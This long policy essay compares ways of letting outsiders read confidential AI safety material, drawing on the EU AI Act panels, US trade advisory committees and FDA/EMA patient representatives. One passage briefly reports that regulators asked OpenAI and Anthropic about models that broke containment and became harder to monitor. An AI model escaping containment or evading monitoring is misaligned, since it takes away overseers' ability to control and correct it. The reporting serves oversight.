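Under Article 90, the Panel can also send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at European level or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter "systemic risk" rules. At least 31 members must agree. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act. It can seek information, evaluate the model or move towards requiring changes from the company. If it does none of these, it closes the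 alert.

Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, so the Commission does not control everything they examine. But only a rapporteur whom officials have appointed for a task can request company documents. Experts who suspect a danger before officials do may therefore have to rely on public evidence, even if the evidence that would persuade 31 colleagues is confidential.

The Panel's secretariat must publish members' names, careers and declarations, along with the Panel's opinions and recommendations. It may withhold an opinion that would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or the Union's "strategic interests". These grounds do not include embarrassment to a company, but officials could interpret "strategic interests" broadly. The regulation does not expressly require the secretariat to publish qualified alerts, so the public may not learn of it if the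 Panel issues one and the AI Office does nothing.

A member who reveals confidential information faces "all appropriate measures", including dismissal, but the regulation sets no fine. The Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office requests, so a professor with a secure job would lose little money if dismissed, though the damage to her reputation could be serious. European treaty law requires members to keep professional secrets even after they leave.

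### The Panel's first months

The Commission gained its full enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. Later that month it asked more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Union's technology chief, said the Commission was drawing on the Panel's recommendations. On October 9 the Panel held a special meeting about AI systems that escape human control.

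After that meeting, members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents, as the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had broken containment, whether Europe was affected, and what the companies had changed. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

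The Panel therefore already influences what companies have to explain. But helping write the Commission's questions does not give an expert the right to read the answers, and the Commission has not stated whether any Panel member read them. In its November account of the Panel's work, the Commission reported no qualified alerts and no requests for documents under the 20-member procedure. It is too early to attribute this to the procedure, because the Panel had held only two regular meetings, and at the second, on November 23, members were still defining their first projects.

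### Benefits and costs of the separation

The separation makes it easier to protect trade secrets and keeps the number of readers small. If every Forum member could read Anthropic's incident files, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral would see them. With the invented yearly leak rate of 0.5 percent per reader used earlier, three readers would have a 1.5 percent chance of at least one leak in a year, compared with 58 percent for all 174 Forum members. Company staff and officials also read the files, so the true difference is smaller.

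The separation also benefits the experts, because a company cannot easily dismiss their technical findings as the demands of its competitors or critics, and they do not have to negotiate those findings with 174 organisations.

But these are mainly reasons to exclude competitors and limit the number of readers. They do not justify barring a consumer association from ever reading one carefully chosen document. The AI Office could give two or three non-commercial Forum members access on the same terms as a rapporteur, without showing anything to OpenAI's representative. Regulation 2025/454 has no such procedure, because it restricts documents obtained at the Panel's request to the rapporteur and contributors.

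Without access to the confidential facts, the Forum can still give useful advice on what an incident report should contain, whether technical standards suit small companies, or which harms the AI Office should take most seriously. But it cannot judge whether a company described a particular incident honestly, whether the AI Office was right to refuse an expert's request, or whether a redaction in a published opinion was justified.

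At the November meetings, the AI Office updated the Forum on its enforcement work and on recent AI incidents, and some members then discussed AI agents in small groups. The AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about agents at the time. Because both companies have seats on the Forum, the Office would have had good reason to leave out anything sensitive. An organisation representing patients would have received the same limited account as the companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the details of their own incidents. Separating seats from access therefore does not ensure that all stakeholders have the same information.

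The Forum also has little power to pursue a case. It prepares opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them, whereas the Panel can itself start work on an alert.

### Hearings as a link

Regulation 2025/454 lets the Panel hold hearings with stakeholders to gather evidence. If at least three members request a hearing, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise it. A hearing could let affected groups contribute their knowledge without reading the confidential file.

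At a European hearing, Whitby could present her logs of the altered records without knowing that the company's report denied any changes. A rapporteur who had read the report would notice the contradiction.

This works only if the rapporteur invites her and asks the right questions. Information also moves in only one direction. The rapporteur could not tell Whitby what the company claimed, so Whitby could not point out an error the rapporteur had overlooked. The secretariat must also publish a hearing's participants and conclusions, so a hospital that wants to keep a break-in private may prefer not to attend.

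The Forum could make hearings more useful by suggesting witnesses from affected groups, and the Panel could reply with a gist of how it had used their evidence. Neither step would require the Forum to see confidential information. The leaders of the two bodies already talk to each other. The Panel's chair and vice-chair spoke at the Forum's November meeting, and two days later the Panel's chair and Lázaro Cabrera both addressed the AI Board, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). Those briefings covered how the bodies might work together and did not test evidence in a particular case.

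### The Oxford proposal for the United Nations

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), published by an AI governance programme at Oxford University, also separated experts from stakeholders, but it gave stakeholders more opportunity to respond to the experts' work. It recommended that a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government write an annual report. Industry and civil society would each have an advisory council. Both councils would meet the experts at least three times a year and comment on a working draft.

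Civil-society groups would not have to share a council with the companies they criticise, whereas on the European Forum they do. They would also see the experts' reasoning while the experts could still change it. A council could add a footnote to the report only if all its members agreed.

The unanimity requirement would make footnotes hard to add. If a council had 20 members and each independently had a 95 percent chance of supporting a particular footnote, all 20 would agree only 36 percent of the time (0.95^20). By contrast, any country on the separate 40-member government council could add a dissenting footnote alone. That council could also change the report's wording by a two-thirds vote, which neither stakeholder council could do.

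The United Nations did not adopt the proposed ban on industry ties. The 40-member scientific panel that the General Assembly confirmed in February 2026 includes Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, according to Gulf News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Barral could not join the European Panel while she worked for an AI provider. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, co-chairs the United Nations panel and also sits on the European one.

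Morse and colleagues were designing a body to summarise scientific knowledge about AI, not to investigate a company's confidential incident reports, so their drafts would usually contain less sensitive material. The European Panel could still borrow the idea by showing the Forum's non-commercial members a draft opinion with the confidential details removed, then publishing their objections beside the final version. If an objection needed the support of, for example, a third of those members rather than all of them, one organisation could not block everyone else's dissent. The members still could not check the removed facts, but they could object if the experts had underestimated the harm to patients.

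## Cleared advisers in trade negotiations

Under the Trade Act of 1974, representatives of companies, unions and public-interest groups sit on American trade advisory committees and hold clearances to read the government's confidential negotiating proposals. The European Union's AI Act separates these two roles of representing outside interests and reading confidential information. The American advisers have had this access for half a century, and it is roughly what Carol Whitby would have if her committee let her read the company's report.

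The Government Accountability Office's *International Trade* (2002) reports that Congress set up the advisory system after businesses complained that their role in earlier trade talks was limited and improvised. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates for the president, runs the committees with other departments. They are subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act's balance rule, but USTR may close a meeting to the public if disclosing the discussion would seriously compromise American trade policy or bargaining positions.

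### Three tiers of committees

The U.S. Code creates three tiers of advisory committees. The top tier is a single committee of up to 45 people, appointed by the president, that gives overall advice. It must include representatives of state or local governments, labor, industry, agriculture, small business, service industries, retailers, environmental and conservation organisations, and consumer interests. Congress added the environmental organisations in 1994. Second-tier committees give general policy advice on subjects such as labor, the environment and Africa. Third-tier committees give technical advice on particular industries, such as chemicals, or on issues that affect many industries, such as customs.

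Only the top committee must include that full list of interests. For the third tier, the law calls for industry, labor, agricultural or service interests in the sector concerned, so consumer and environmental groups have no guaranteed place. Yet the third tier met most often in the years GAO examined, and its members were much more satisfied with the topics officials chose for briefings.

| Tier | Type of advice | Average meetings per committee per year, 1999–2001 | Satisfied with briefing topics | Satisfied with government's response to advice |
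|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overall policy | 1.7 | 36% | 38% |
| 2 | General policy | 2.5 | 49% | 29% |
| 3 | Technical | 3.7 | 84% | 42% |

The satisfaction figures come from a survey that 515 members and their staff answered in early 2002. Only 55 percent of second-tier members replied, while 78 percent of third-tier members did, so the comparison between the tiers is rough.

### From nomination to comment

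The *ITAC Operations Manual* (U.S. Department of Commerce and USTR, 2018) sets out the procedure for the industry committees in the third tier. A candidate must be an American citizen who represents an American organisation, and cannot be a full-time government employee or a registered foreign agent. The commerce secretary and the trade representative jointly appoint members and can dismiss them at will. Members receive no pay or travel expenses.

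The Commerce Department then investigates the candidate for a Secret clearance, which can take several months. It may grant temporary access after a preliminary check. Before attending a meeting, a new member must have a security briefing and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The clearance ends with the membership, but the duty to protect the information continues.

Members see two kinds of restricted material: classified documents, which they may read only in government buildings, and "trade-sensitive" information, which is unclassified but which officials expect would harm American trade aims if published. The government may, for example, share in confidence its fallback offers and its estimates of another country's bargaining power. USTR posts negotiating documents on a password-protected website where members can comment on them but may not download or print them. The agency monitors who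 logs in and which documents they open. A reading room in Washington holds papers that the government cannot send electronically.

According to the manual, members may need to consult people outside the committee but may never reveal classified information when they do. For trade-sensitive matters, it advises them to avoid specifics, broaden the question and speak hypothetically. For example, a union official who has read an offer to cut the tariff on truck parts could ask union members how cheaper imported vehicles would affect them, without mentioning trucks or the offer. Members must also keep their committee's advice confidential.

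They can give that advice in closed meetings or in writing. USTR does not have to follow the advice, but by law it must tell committees when it departs significantly from their recommendations. The affected committees must also report on a finished agreement to the president, Congress and USTR no later than 30 days after the president notifies Congress that he intends to enter it. These reports let advisers who failed to persuade the negotiators make their case to legislators who may still vote on the deal.

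### Who holds the seats

On March 30, 2023, the American Economic Liberties Project's *Business Interests Dominate U.S. Trade Advisory System* (2023) counted 479 individual advisers on 27 committees. The group, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, classified each adviser by the organisation they represented. It put 401, or 84 percent, in the business category, which included small firms, trade associations and agricultural promotion boards as well as large corporations. Unions were the main group outside business, with 23 unions represented.

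In The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, Dayen reported the same percentage that month but gave the total as 482. His figures came from the same project, so they do not independently confirm its count. USTR gives a total of about 700 advisers on 26 committees. It may count people once for each committee they sit on, or the number may be old. WITA's *The Private Sector and Other Stakeholders in Trade*, which reproduces a Congressional Research Service summary, gave the same total when there were 28 committees.

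The share of business members varies greatly between committees. In March 2023 the Biden administration appointed 14 new members to the top committee, only six of whom represented corporations, and business lacked a majority for the first time in the committee's history. The Labor Advisory Committee consisted entirely of union representatives. But Dayen found that 18 of the 19 members of the digital economy committee represented companies or trade associations, and none represented consumers or workers. The overall business share stayed at 84 percent after the top committee changed, because that committee is such a small part of the system.

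### The same documents, with fewer people to read them

USTR's *A Note on Stakeholder Consultation* had answered similar criticism in early 2014. It said that committee members could comment on all draft American proposals before other countries saw them, and that "all advisors have access to the same information." Even if that was true, it answered only the complaint about access. The drug industry could still hold twenty seats and a union's members only one, even if they all read the same drafts.

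Advisers also did not have equal access to one another's discussions. According to infojustice (2014), a website on intellectual property and the public interest, members of the labor and environment committees could not attend industry committee meetings. They could read the proposal under discussion but could not hear or challenge what the industry advisers said about it. In testimony published by CPATH, a public-health group that studies trade, a cleared member of the environment committee complained that he could hardly find out when the top committee met or what it decided.

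Staff matter too, because trade proposals are long and technical. GAO reports that one industry committee received the draft text of an agreement with Chile just before a holiday. Eight to ten of its members, mostly lawyers, went to the Commerce Department's reading room and checked it line by line. They gave USTR many changes, which American negotiators presented to Chile. A consumer group with one trade specialist might not have had time to do the same work, even with permission to read every page.

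Unions had trouble getting officials to listen. Their full committee did not meet between 1994 and 2002, though its steering committee did. USTR had no official liaison to the committee from 1993 to 2001. None of the labor members who answered GAO's survey was satisfied with the government's response to its advice. In 2000 the three labor representatives on the top committee temporarily resigned after its chair said it would meet only once and discuss only trade relations with China.

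Some of these problems affected business as well. Thirty percent of all respondents told GAO that officials rarely or never asked for advice early enough to use it. Only 22 percent said that officials always or almost always told them about significant departures from their advice, even though the law required officials to explain why they rejected advice.

GAO's *International Trade* (2007) reexamined the advisory system as part of a wider review of trade agreements and consultation. By then, Congress had let agencies charter trade committees for four years instead of two, after GAO suggested a longer period. But GAO's *International Trade* (2009) later reported to Congress that the Labor Advisory Committee still had a two-year charter. Delays in renewing charters and appointing members could use up much of that time. The committee could not give official advice while it lacked a charter,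 so the unions could not always exercise their legal right to advise.

### American proposals and joint texts

Sources disagree about which drafts advisers could see. An American proposal sets out what the United States wants, while a joint negotiating text combines proposals from all the countries and usually shows which countries support each passage. An adviser who sees only the proposal can suggest better wording but cannot tell which points other countries have accepted or what the United States might have to give up.

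GAO wrote in 2002 that USTR often showed advisers "text of draft agreements", and its Chilean example involved a negotiating text. GAO did not specify whether that text included Chile's proposals. More than a decade later, during talks on the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve countries, Jacobi reported in *Secrets and influence in trade negotiations* that advisers did not receive the negotiating text. Similarly, USTR promised access to American proposals in its 2014 note but did not mention joint texts.

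Law360's *USTR Opens TPP Text For Cleared Advisers* then reported that USTR had officially allowed committee members to view the Trans-Pacific negotiating texts. The change probably came between early 2014 and May 2015, when Michael Wessel, a cleared liaison to two of the committees, wrote in Politico that he had read parts of the text. He complained that the secure website was out of date and that officials sometimes supplied edited summaries instead of the text itself.

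The accounts therefore mostly describe different talks and different years. In the Pacific talks, advisers at first saw American proposals and later saw at least parts of the joint text. The other countries had not required the earlier restriction. Their confidentiality agreement with the United States let each government show documents to people outside government who took part in its domestic consultations and needed to see them. USTR could choose how much to share, and a later trade representative could change that choice. An AI committee's rules should specify whether a member with "access" gets the company's report, the underlying logs or a summary.

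### The environmental groups' lawsuit

Northwest Ecosystem Alliance and other environmental groups sued in 1999 for seats on two industry committees, one on lumber and wood and one on paper. Both committees had only industry representatives. The government argued that a committee was balanced if it represented its own industry broadly, and that other committees could represent other interests.

Judge Barbara Rothstein, of the federal trial court in western Washington State, rejected this argument on November 9, 1999. She held that each committee had to be balanced separately. The two committees regularly advised on matters that affected forests, and their positions directly opposed those of the environmental groups. She found that trade in wood and paper was "inextricably intertwined" with protecting the environment, according to Earthjustice's *Court Orders U.S. Trade Representative to Include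 Environmentalists on WTO Advisory Committees*, a statement by the groups' lawyers. She ordered the government to make a good-faith effort to appoint at least one qualified environmental representative to each committee.

The government appealed but later dropped the appeal, as Earthjustice's *U.S. DROPS APPEAL ON INTERNATIONAL TRADE PANELS* reported. It appointed environmental members, and in 2002 GAO heard that both committees were working productively. One environmentalist among a dozen or so industry members could not win a vote, but could read the same drafts and object in the same meeting.

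A similar suit over the chemicals committee had a worse result. The government agreed in 2001 to appoint an environmental representative. Several industry members then sued to block the appointment and lost, partly because the court held that they had no standing. An interim representative attended eight of the committee's next nine meetings but declined to continue after March 2002. The government had no replacement ready, and the committee had not met again when GAO reported that September. By then the Commerce Department had announced that non-governmental organisations did not qualify for its other industry committees.

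CPATH also sued for public-health seats. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose region includes Washington State, ruled that the law gave judges no usable standard for deciding whether a trade committee was balanced. Later plaintiffs in the region therefore could not use Rothstein's approach. Groups won some seats by other means. CPATH (2014) reports that pressure from health groups led to the appointment of a tobacco-control representative to an agricultural committee in 2005. The 2018 manual also lets officials appoint people from non-governmental organisations to industry committees "from time to time".

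### The public-interest committee that never met

In February 2014 Michael Froman, the trade representative, announced a Public Interest Trade Advisory Committee for academics and non-governmental organisations. USTR's *Request for Comments From the Public and Nominations* (2014) placed the committee in the second tier.

Public-interest groups disagreed about whether this was progress. Legal academics writing through PIJIP (2014), a university programme on intellectual property, praised the committee's aims and asked for seats on it. infojustice objected that USTR had accepted industry's preferred solution of putting industry's critics on a separate committee. The heads of the industry committees had proposed separate committees before GAO's 2002 review. One warned that business members would speak less freely if they feared that environmentalists might release sensitive information. Several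 non-governmental organisations replied that separation would "ghettoize" them.

The other dispute was over secrecy. Techdirt's *USTR Thinks A Non-Transparent 'Public Interest' Committee Will Mollify Critics; It Won't* argued that a confidential committee would not meet demands for transparency. A year after Froman's speech, Inside U.S. Trade's *A Year After Unveiling, 'PITAC' Stalled Due To Fight Over Secrecy Rules* reported that the committee did not exist and that USTR and the groups were deadlocked over its rules on sharing information. USTR's current list of committees does not include it.

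The deadlock is understandable, because a clearance could hamper a campaigning group more than a company. A company can use what it learns to lobby negotiators privately, whereas campaigners often depend on public pressure. If a campaigner joined the committee and a draft later leaked, she might have to keep quiet about a document that her uncleared colleagues could criticise line by line.

### The European Commission's advisory group

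The European Commission organized its advisers differently for its talks with the United States on the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership. In January 2014 it created a single advisory group of 14 members, split equally between business and other interests, including workers, consumers, health and the environment. The American system rarely allowed consumer and union members to sit with business in equal numbers. Members of the European group could consult restricted European documents in a reading room but had to keep them confidential.

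From January 2015 the Commission also published many of its own proposals. A consumer organisation could then have its staff or an independent lawyer check a proposal, which holding a seat did not allow. The Commission still restricted access to the joint texts, which included American positions.

The talks stalled in 2016 without an agreement, so nobody can compare a final text with what the European advisers asked for. Having equal numbers of business and non-business advisers also didn't remove the differences in staff between the two sides. But the group's existence weakens the claim that confidential trade advice requires a large business majority.

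### What the outsiders changed

The clearest example of a change to a negotiating text is the one industry's lawyers made to the Chilean agreement. There is less evidence that non-business members had influence. Members and negotiators told GAO that the environment committee contributed significantly to President Clinton's executive order on reviewing the environmental effects of trade agreements. They also said that members from business and environmental groups often could not agree, and that few recognised environmental organisations still took part.

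In a 2014 note, USTR credited unions with shaping the Trans-Pacific Partnership's rules on forced labor, child labor and collective bargaining. USTR had an interest in saying so because it was defending its consultations. It also traced enforceable labor standards to a 2007 agreement with House Democrats, which suggests that unions gained at least as much through Congress as through their committee.

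The replacement for the North American Free Trade Agreement is a better example of how access and political pressure can work together. In September 2018 the Labor Advisory Committee reported that the new agreement's labor rules still needed stronger enforcement. House Democrats, whose votes the administration needed, then negotiated changes, including a faster procedure for complaints about particular factories. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, endorsed the result in December 2019. Its access probably helped it make specific demands, but the pressure on the administration came from Congress.

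A large majority of seats does not guarantee influence either. Dayen worried in 2023 that the industry-dominated digital committee would help secure trade rules that stopped governments from inspecting the source code of AI programs for discrimination. That October, USTR withdrew its support for such rules on source code at the World Trade Organization, despite strong objections from technology companies. Katherine Tai, the trade representative at the time, had different priorities from most of her cleared advisers.

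### Leaks and their sources

Confidential trade texts leak often. Drafts from the Trans-Pacific talks leaked every year from 2011 to 2015, several of them through WikiLeaks. In 2016 Greenpeace Netherlands published 248 pages of texts from the transatlantic talks. Nobody has publicly identified the sources of most of these leaks, and no cleared American adviser appears to have been named as the source of a major one.

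That is weak evidence that advisers are safe, because an unidentified source could be anyone with access. But the contents of some leaks make advisers less likely suspects. The intellectual property chapter that WikiLeaks published in November 2013 was a joint text marked with each country's position. If Jacobi is right, American advisers could not yet see that text, while officials from twelve governments could.

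When more is known about a leak, the evidence tends to point towards government. In 2015 the Commission responded to leaked reports on the transatlantic talks by making national officials read the next one in a secure room in Brussels. In 2019, before a general election, 451 pages of British notes on trade discussions with the United States appeared online. Reuters later reported that hackers had stolen them from the email account of Liam Fox, a former trade secretary.

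The trade record cannot be used to estimate how likely an outside member of an AI committee is to leak. If each reader had a 0.5 percent chance of leaking in a year, the invented rate used earlier, the chance of at least one leak among 479 advisers who all read the same text would be 91 percent. Texts did leak in each of those five years of Trans-Pacific negotiations, but so many officials had copies that the leaks are almost no evidence of how often advisers leak.

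### How trade texts differ from AI hazards

Trade advisers mainly read their own government's secrets. American law does not let them see the trade secrets and confidential financial information that companies submit for trade negotiations. Officials and certain members of Congress may see that material, but advisers may get only a combined version that does not identify the firm. Much of an AI company's incident report could count as such information. The trade system is therefore a stronger precedent for showing outsiders government plans, such as a draft rule on when companies must stop training, than for showing them one company's files.

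A leak of AI safety information would also do different damage from a leak of trade documents. A leaked fallback offer can weaken a country's position, but it loses most of its value once negotiators publish the final agreement. A leaked software flaw could let one person break into a hospital's computers within hours, and a leaked method for making a pathogen deadlier could remain dangerous for decades. USTR's website records which documents each member opens, which may help investigators find a leaker but would not undo that kind of harm.

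Trade talks usually last long enough that a new adviser can wait months for a clearance and still take part. Whitby's committee might have only a week, so it would have to clear a pool of hospital, utility and other representatives before an incident happened. Some of them might serve for years without being needed.

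## Patients, consumers and the public in medicine and biosecurity

Medical regulators have let patients and consumers read companies' confidential data for decades, and researchers have studied some of the meetings closely. The trade committees show that outsiders can get access to secret documents, but the medical committees provide better evidence on whether those outsiders then speak, vote and change the result.

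### Seats at the Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults advisory committees on difficult decisions about drugs, vaccines and medical devices, but makes the final decisions itself. According to FDA guidance, a typical committee has nine standing members, mostly scientists and doctors, and temporary members join for particular meetings. At 88 meetings between 2017 and 2021, the median attendance was 15 members, and half of all participants were temporary, according to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*.

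Some members are there to speak for other people. A consumer representative serves for up to four years. A patient representative, who has the disease under discussion or cares for someone who does, usually attends a single meeting. An industry representative speaks for companies in general.

Consumer representatives vote on the FDA's drug and vaccine committees but not on its device panels. Sources disagree about whether patient representatives vote. The Milken Institute's *Comment Letter Optimizing FDA Advisory Committees* (2024) describes them as non-voting, while PharmaNewsIntel's *Understanding FDA Advisory Committees, Aims, and Members* quotes the FDA calling them temporary voting members. The sources probably differ because patient representatives generally vote on drug committees but not on device panels. Industry representatives vote only on procedural matters, such as meeting dates.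 The tobacco committee has a similar arrangement. Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Seeks Two New Voting Members for Tobacco Advisory Committee* (2026) lists a voting member for the general public and a nonvoting alternate for tobacco growers.

Access to trade secrets follows a different rule, which CustomsMobile's *Determination to close portions of advisory committee meetings* reproduces. The FDA may close part of a meeting to discuss trade secrets, but never a whole meeting. Voting members may stay for the closed part, and so may a nonvoting consumer representative who is a special government employee, the temporary status that the virologist would have. The rule does not list nonvoting industry representatives among those who may stay.

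| Member | Votes on the advice? | May stay for trade secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer representative, drug committee | Yes | Yes |
| Consumer representative, device panel | No | Yes, as a special government employee |
| Patient representative | Generally on drug committees only | Yes, if she votes |
| Industry representative | No | No |

An AI committee could copy this rule to let Carol Whitby read a company's incident report while keeping the company's competitors out of the meeting. The rule also discourages favours, because if officials knowingly let in someone who is not entitled to attend, that part of the meeting becomes open to any interested person.

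However, the FDA's experience is a weaker precedent for handling secrets than the rule suggests, because committees discuss most drugs in public and the agency publishes the briefing papers beforehand with trade secrets removed. A patient representative therefore often sees much the same evidence as the public.

### Choosing consumer members and checking their ties

Consumer groups help choose the consumer representatives on FDA advisory committees. According to the FDA's *Request for Nominations for Individuals and Consumer Organizations for Advisory Committees* (2025), the agency picks at least two qualified nominees and sends a ballot to the participating groups. The nominee with the most votes ordinarily gets the seat. The vote gives the representative some authority from organised consumers, though the FDA decides who is on the ballot. Representatives must be able to analyse technical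 data and understand research design. This requirement partly answers the objection that lay members cannot follow the evidence, but it also excludes many ordinary consumers.

FDA expects consumer representatives to question companies from a consumer's perspective and to keep in touch with consumer organisations, and it offers them staff support. The regulation on nonvoting members, as FindLaw publishes it, requires them to seek the views of the people they represent and report on the committee's progress. It also forbids "unseemly advocacy" and lets the commissioner remove a member who breaks the rules. A similar ban for members of an AI committee would give an agency an excuse to dismiss Whitby for pressing an awkward point.

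Conflict screening works better for scientists than for patient and consumer representatives. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 voting meetings of drug committees between 2013 and 2022, attended by 98 patient representatives and 39 consumer representatives. They searched meeting records, websites and annual reports for advocacy groups each representative was active in that year, then looked for drug companies among the groups' donors. At 38 percent of meetings, at least one representative was active in a group that took drug-company money. At 11 percent, the money came from the company whose drug was under review. On the nervous system committee, the consumer representative had a tie to an industry-funded group at 89 percent of meetings.

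These are probably underestimates, because Kanter and Mankowitz counted a group as having no drug-company donors when they could not find its donors. The FDA's disclosure form asks about such ties in a section called "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2 percent of the form and does not mention advocacy groups. A member who declares such a tie can still take part with a waiver, and the agency has never published these waivers.

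Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties affected anyone's vote. A rare-disease group may take a company's money because nobody else will fund it, and its members may still want the company's drug to be safe. But an AI committee that asked Whitby only about her own shares and salary would not learn about an AI company's grant to her hospital association.

### Speaking time and close votes

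Members without medical or statistical training speak less than physicians on the FDA's device panels. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* analysed transcripts of 49 meetings between 2011 and 2016, in which 536 voting members spoke an average of about 1,230 words each. After adjusting for other characteristics, voting members who were neither physicians nor biostatisticians spoke 213 fewer words than physicians. Biostatisticians spoke 373 more words than physicians, and women spoke 187 fewer than men.

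Members who spoke more were more likely to vote against the majority. A member who already disagrees has more to explain, so this does not prove that speaking makes people independent. The study leaves out the consumer representatives on these panels, who have no vote.

Patient representatives who do vote may vote differently from the experts. According to *Surprising Conflicts of Advisory Committee Speakers*, Joseph Golec, a finance professor who co-wrote a 2015 report on the committees, found that these representatives recommended approval more often than other members, but he warned that the sample was small. People with a serious illness may reasonably accept more risk for a chance of treatment. Whitby's patients would have less reason to take risks for an AI company, since they bear the danger of another training run and may gain little from the resulting model.

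Whitby's vote decides the outcome on a nine-member committee when the other eight members split four to four. If each of the eight independently supports a restart with probability *p*, the chance of that split is 70*p*^4(1 − *p*)^4. This is 27 percent if each member is equally likely to vote either way, but less than 5 percent if each has an 80 percent chance of supporting the restart. The formula assumes that members don't influence one another's votes, so it leaves out what may be her main influence, persuading a colleague.

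In April 2016, an FDA committee considered eteplirsen, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The patient representative, who had the disease, was one of 13 voting members. The committee voted 7–6 that the evidence was insufficient for accelerated approval, so one member switching sides would have reversed its advice. The FDA approved the drug that September anyway.

The agency usually follows its advisers, and did so after 85 percent of the meetings between 2017 and 2021. That figure measures the influence of whole committees, though, and *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, did not separate the effect of patients' and consumers' votes from that of the experts' votes. Kanter and Mankowitz note that at least 60 percent of committee votes are not unanimous, so lay members could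 influence some outcomes, but this does not show that they do.

### Empty seats and missing meetings

Lay members have no influence if an agency does not fill their seats or convene their committees. In its June 2025 notice, the FDA listed 29 consumer seats that were vacant or soon would be, and wanted 25 filled immediately. Public-interest groups complained at an FDA listening session that other consumer seats had gone to people with ties to academia, industry or patient groups, according to Citeline's *Advisory Committee Consumer Reps Often Fail To Represent Consumer Interests*.

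In April 2025, FDA leaders announced limits on industry employees serving as committee members and promised patients and caregivers a larger role. Serebrov (2025), in *Clarification*, reported that the change might have little practical effect on drug and device committees. The agency then held fewer meetings, which left patients and caregivers fewer chances to advise it. According to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*, it convened seven in 2025, compared with an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024, and went against the committees' advice in three of the seven.

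The FDA's advisory committee meetings on drugs resumed on April 30, 2026, after a nine-month gap. Advisers voted 6–3 against one cancer drug and 7–1 for a new use of another (McKenzie, *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'*). By July new leaders were scheduling more meetings, but the committee on gene and cell therapies had only four standing members shortly before it was due to meet (BioSpace, *FDA has recommitted to adcomms*). In September the agency began a national search for experts and consumer representatives (FDA, 2026). It still needed to fill the consumer seats immediately, according to Akin's *FDA Seeks To Recruit Scientific Expertise And Consumer Voices To Advisory Committees* (2026).

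### Patients at the European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the European Union, gives patients permanent voting seats on its committees for rare diseases, children's medicines, advanced therapies and drug safety. The European Commission appoints representatives of patient organisations to these seats, and they read the confidential files that companies submit. The rare-disease committee has three patient representatives alongside a member from each EU country. The three could not win a vote alone, but a patient representative, Yann Le Cam, served as the committee's vice-chair for six years.

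Each member declares interests and signs a confidentiality undertaking. The agency offers training and pays for travel. Patient organisations that want to work with the agency must disclose their funding. This requirement addresses the gap that Kanter and Mankowitz found at the FDA more directly than a form about personal finances would.

The committee that recommends whether to approve most new medicines had no patient members when the agency set up these arrangements. Since 2014, the committee has invited individual patients to discuss particular medicines, but they can't vote. In 2023, the European Commission proposed giving patient representatives seats on the committee and merging several specialist committees into a simpler structure. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member countries reached a provisional deal on the wider reform in December 2025.

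The European Medicines Agency (EMA) consults patients when it advises companies on how to design their trials. *The Added Value of Patient Engagement in Early Dialogue at EMA* (2022) reports that patients' comments led to a change in the development plan in about one case in five and prompted further reflection in just over half. A patient might, for example, point out that sick people will not travel to a hospital every week for a trial. Agency staff largely wrote the paper, so the agency was judging its own programme. The patients were also advising as individuals before a company ran its trial, so the result does not show that a patient with a committee seat can change a decision about a finished product.

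### Outsiders on research-ethics boards

In the United States, an institutional review board must approve most federally funded research on people before it begins. The board needs at least five members, including one who has no other connection with the institution and one whose main concerns are not scientific. One person can meet both requirements. A full board generally cannot approve a study unless a non-scientist is present, but it can do so without the unaffiliated member.

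These members often read confidential research plans and can vote, but they tend to play a smaller part than the scientists. Charles Lidz and colleagues recorded board meetings at ten American academic medical centres and reported in 2012 that community members were less likely than others to act as designated reviewers, who read a proposal closely and open the discussion. A member who speaks after two scientists have summarised the study has to disagree with them to change the direction of the discussion.

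In 2012 interviews by Robert Klitzman, 46 chairs, administrators and members of ethics boards at American research institutions disagreed about what made someone a community member and whether that person represented anybody. Some community members felt unable to keep up when the discussion turned to science. Boards valued community members' help with consent forms because they noticed passages that patients would not understand. In earlier interviews, which Sohini Sengupta and Bernard Lo published in 2003, unaffiliated and non-scientist members generally liked the work, but some said that scientists had treated them with little respect, and they wanted more training.

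Interviews cannot show how often a board ignored someone, and they miss people who resigned because they felt useless. *Professional and academic profile of the Brazilian research ethics committees*, a survey of 84 committee chairs, reports that committees had difficulty keeping members, especially community representatives, for long periods.

"Unaffiliated" can also describe someone very close to the profession under review. In *Community Member's Perspective*, Butcher (2020) describes joining a Louisiana hospital's board to represent the public after more than 50 years as a research scientist. He had spent 25 of those years representing researchers' needs on ethics boards, and had worked at the hospital for a time after Hurricane Katrina. His experience surely helped the board understand the science, but he was not a typical patient. An AI committee could make the same mistake by giving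 its public seat to a retired AI executive.

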